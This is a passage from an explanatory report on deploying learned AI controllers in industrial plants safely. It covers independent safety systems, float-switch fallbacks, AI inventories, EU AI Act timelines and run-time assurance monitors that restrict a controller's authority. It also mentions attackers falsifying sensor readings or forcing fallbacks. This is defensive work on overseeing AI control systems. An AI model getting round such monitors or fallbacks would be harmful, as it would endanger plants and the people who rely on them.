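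These methods need at least some readings that the attacker can't alter, which makes a separate safety system with its own sensors very valuable. Three identical sensors connected to one PLC don't help if the attacker controls that PLC. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the related point that copies of a component share its design faults, while different sensors or algorithms are less likely to share them. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, restricts using one device for both control and safety where its failure would both cause the danger and disable the protection. CISA also recommends separating the control and safety networks, and says that if an attacker reaches the safety network, shutting the process down can limit the harm to lost money.

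An independent fallback for the tank could be as simple as two float switches, at 1.6 and 2.4 metres, connected to a relay. When the water drops to the lower float, the relay takes control of the valve from the learned controller and opens it fully. When the water reaches the upper float, the relay closes the valve. At normal demand, the level would swing between 1.2 and 2.4 metres until an engineer arrived. This is crude, but a false level reading could not affect it because the relay doesn't use one. The company would have to buy and test the switches at every tank. For some processes, an equivalent fallback is far more expensive or doesn't exist.

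### Running without the model

A plant has to know where its models are before it can fall back safely. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them. Inventory tools for OT mostly monitor network traffic, because an active scan can knock an old device offline. They may miss an AI feature that sends nothing. CISA notes that old OT products rarely come with a list of their software components, so the plant often has to ask the vendor.

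The December guidance recommends contracts that let the operator, not the vendor, control when AI features are on, and that require the vendor to report any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Buyers should also ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. A large refinery can insist on such terms more easily than a small water company. Even when a buyer gets these terms, switching off a prediction feature doesn't necessarily remove the database or open network port that came with it.

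Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA's April guide recommends tested backups of controller programs and startup values, with licensed engineering software on site to restore them. For a learned controller, the backups should include the conventional program it replaced. The plant then has to maintain both, updating the conventional program as the process changes.

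An attacker might force a plant into its fallback, for instance by making a healthy model look faulty. If the fallback is sound, the damage is mostly financial. The ENEOS column used about 40% less steam under its learned controller than under manual control, so switching back would raise its steam use by about two-thirds.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

Neither guide requires a plant to do anything. The December guidance states that every action under it is voluntary, and the April guide only makes recommendations, mainly to US government bodies.

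IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It defines four security levels, from protection against accidental or casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Its requirements include authentication, restricted data flow and system integrity. They apply to AI components and address the risks these share with other software well, but meeting them does not show that a model has learned the right behaviour. IEC revised the part on plant owners' security programmes in 2024.

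Work on AI in functional safety is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. It distinguishes between AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on one. Engineers who pair a learned controller with a fully independent SIS would be aiming for the last category. ISO and IEC then began work on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is intended to include requirements.

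The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and most factories are not on that list, though some of their machines fall under product rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the infrastructure rules now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

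Late standards are one reason for the delay. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding rules, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared, covering quality management. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the Commission must add the AI requirements to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

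Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The amended definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes a component with a safety function and one whose failure endangers people or property. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the second test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. The tank's learned controller might qualify because it could drain the firefighting reserve. A learned monitor that only looks for intruders probably would not, since the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's guidelines on such questions, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), were still a draft in May 2026 and state that they are not binding.

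### Should AI have active control?

The NCSC says analytics should only observe. CISA and ASD's ACSC are slightly less strict and advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays. They are stricter about language models, which they conclude "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The case for Simplex is consistent with this, because Simplex relies on a safe controller and a decision module that engineers can verify, and nobody can verify a language model that way.

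The main disagreement is about learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) would allow a learned controller to act as long as its authority depends on a monitor and a verified fallback. ENEOS used a practical version of this approach, with output limits and its existing interlocks. Ghanem applies the same principle to a learned system that adjusts a plant's cyber defences, where separate rules check each proposed change before it takes effect. He argues that penalising bad actions during training is not enough, because "a reward shaped to discourage unsafe actions is not a circuit that prevents them."

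Supporters of run time assurance disagree about how much of the protection must be proven in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup and has the system calculate a safe way out as it runs. The second approach takes less work in advance but more computing on every cycle, which may be a problem on an old PLC.

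Human approval may not be a stronger check than a verified rule. An operator can notice problems that the rule doesn't cover, such as a command that makes no sense on a rainy day. But if a level reading is false, the operator sees the same false reading as the controller. Operators who have to approve many commands may also stop checking them carefully, and a fast process may leave no time for approval.

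In an intermediate design, a learned model chooses the settings and a conventional controller applies them. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated industrial process and reports that it matched the best learned controller's performance while keeping the reliability of a classical one. On the tank, a model might propose a new value for K. Any value between 0 and 200 percentage points per metre keeps the hourly loop stable, so an engineer only has to check that one number is in that range. The tank would still be exposed to a false level reading, and the design would give up whatever a network could gain by reacting to many measurements at once.

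The choice between letting a model control equipment and limiting it to advice should depend mainly on whether the plant can detect danger without trusting the model's input data. The water company can do so with two float switches, so it could reasonably let a learned controller run the tank. If a reactor's critical temperature comes from a single sensor that an intruder could falsify, the plant should install an independent sensor before it gives a model control. Until then, the model should only advise, and the operator also needs another way to check the temperature.
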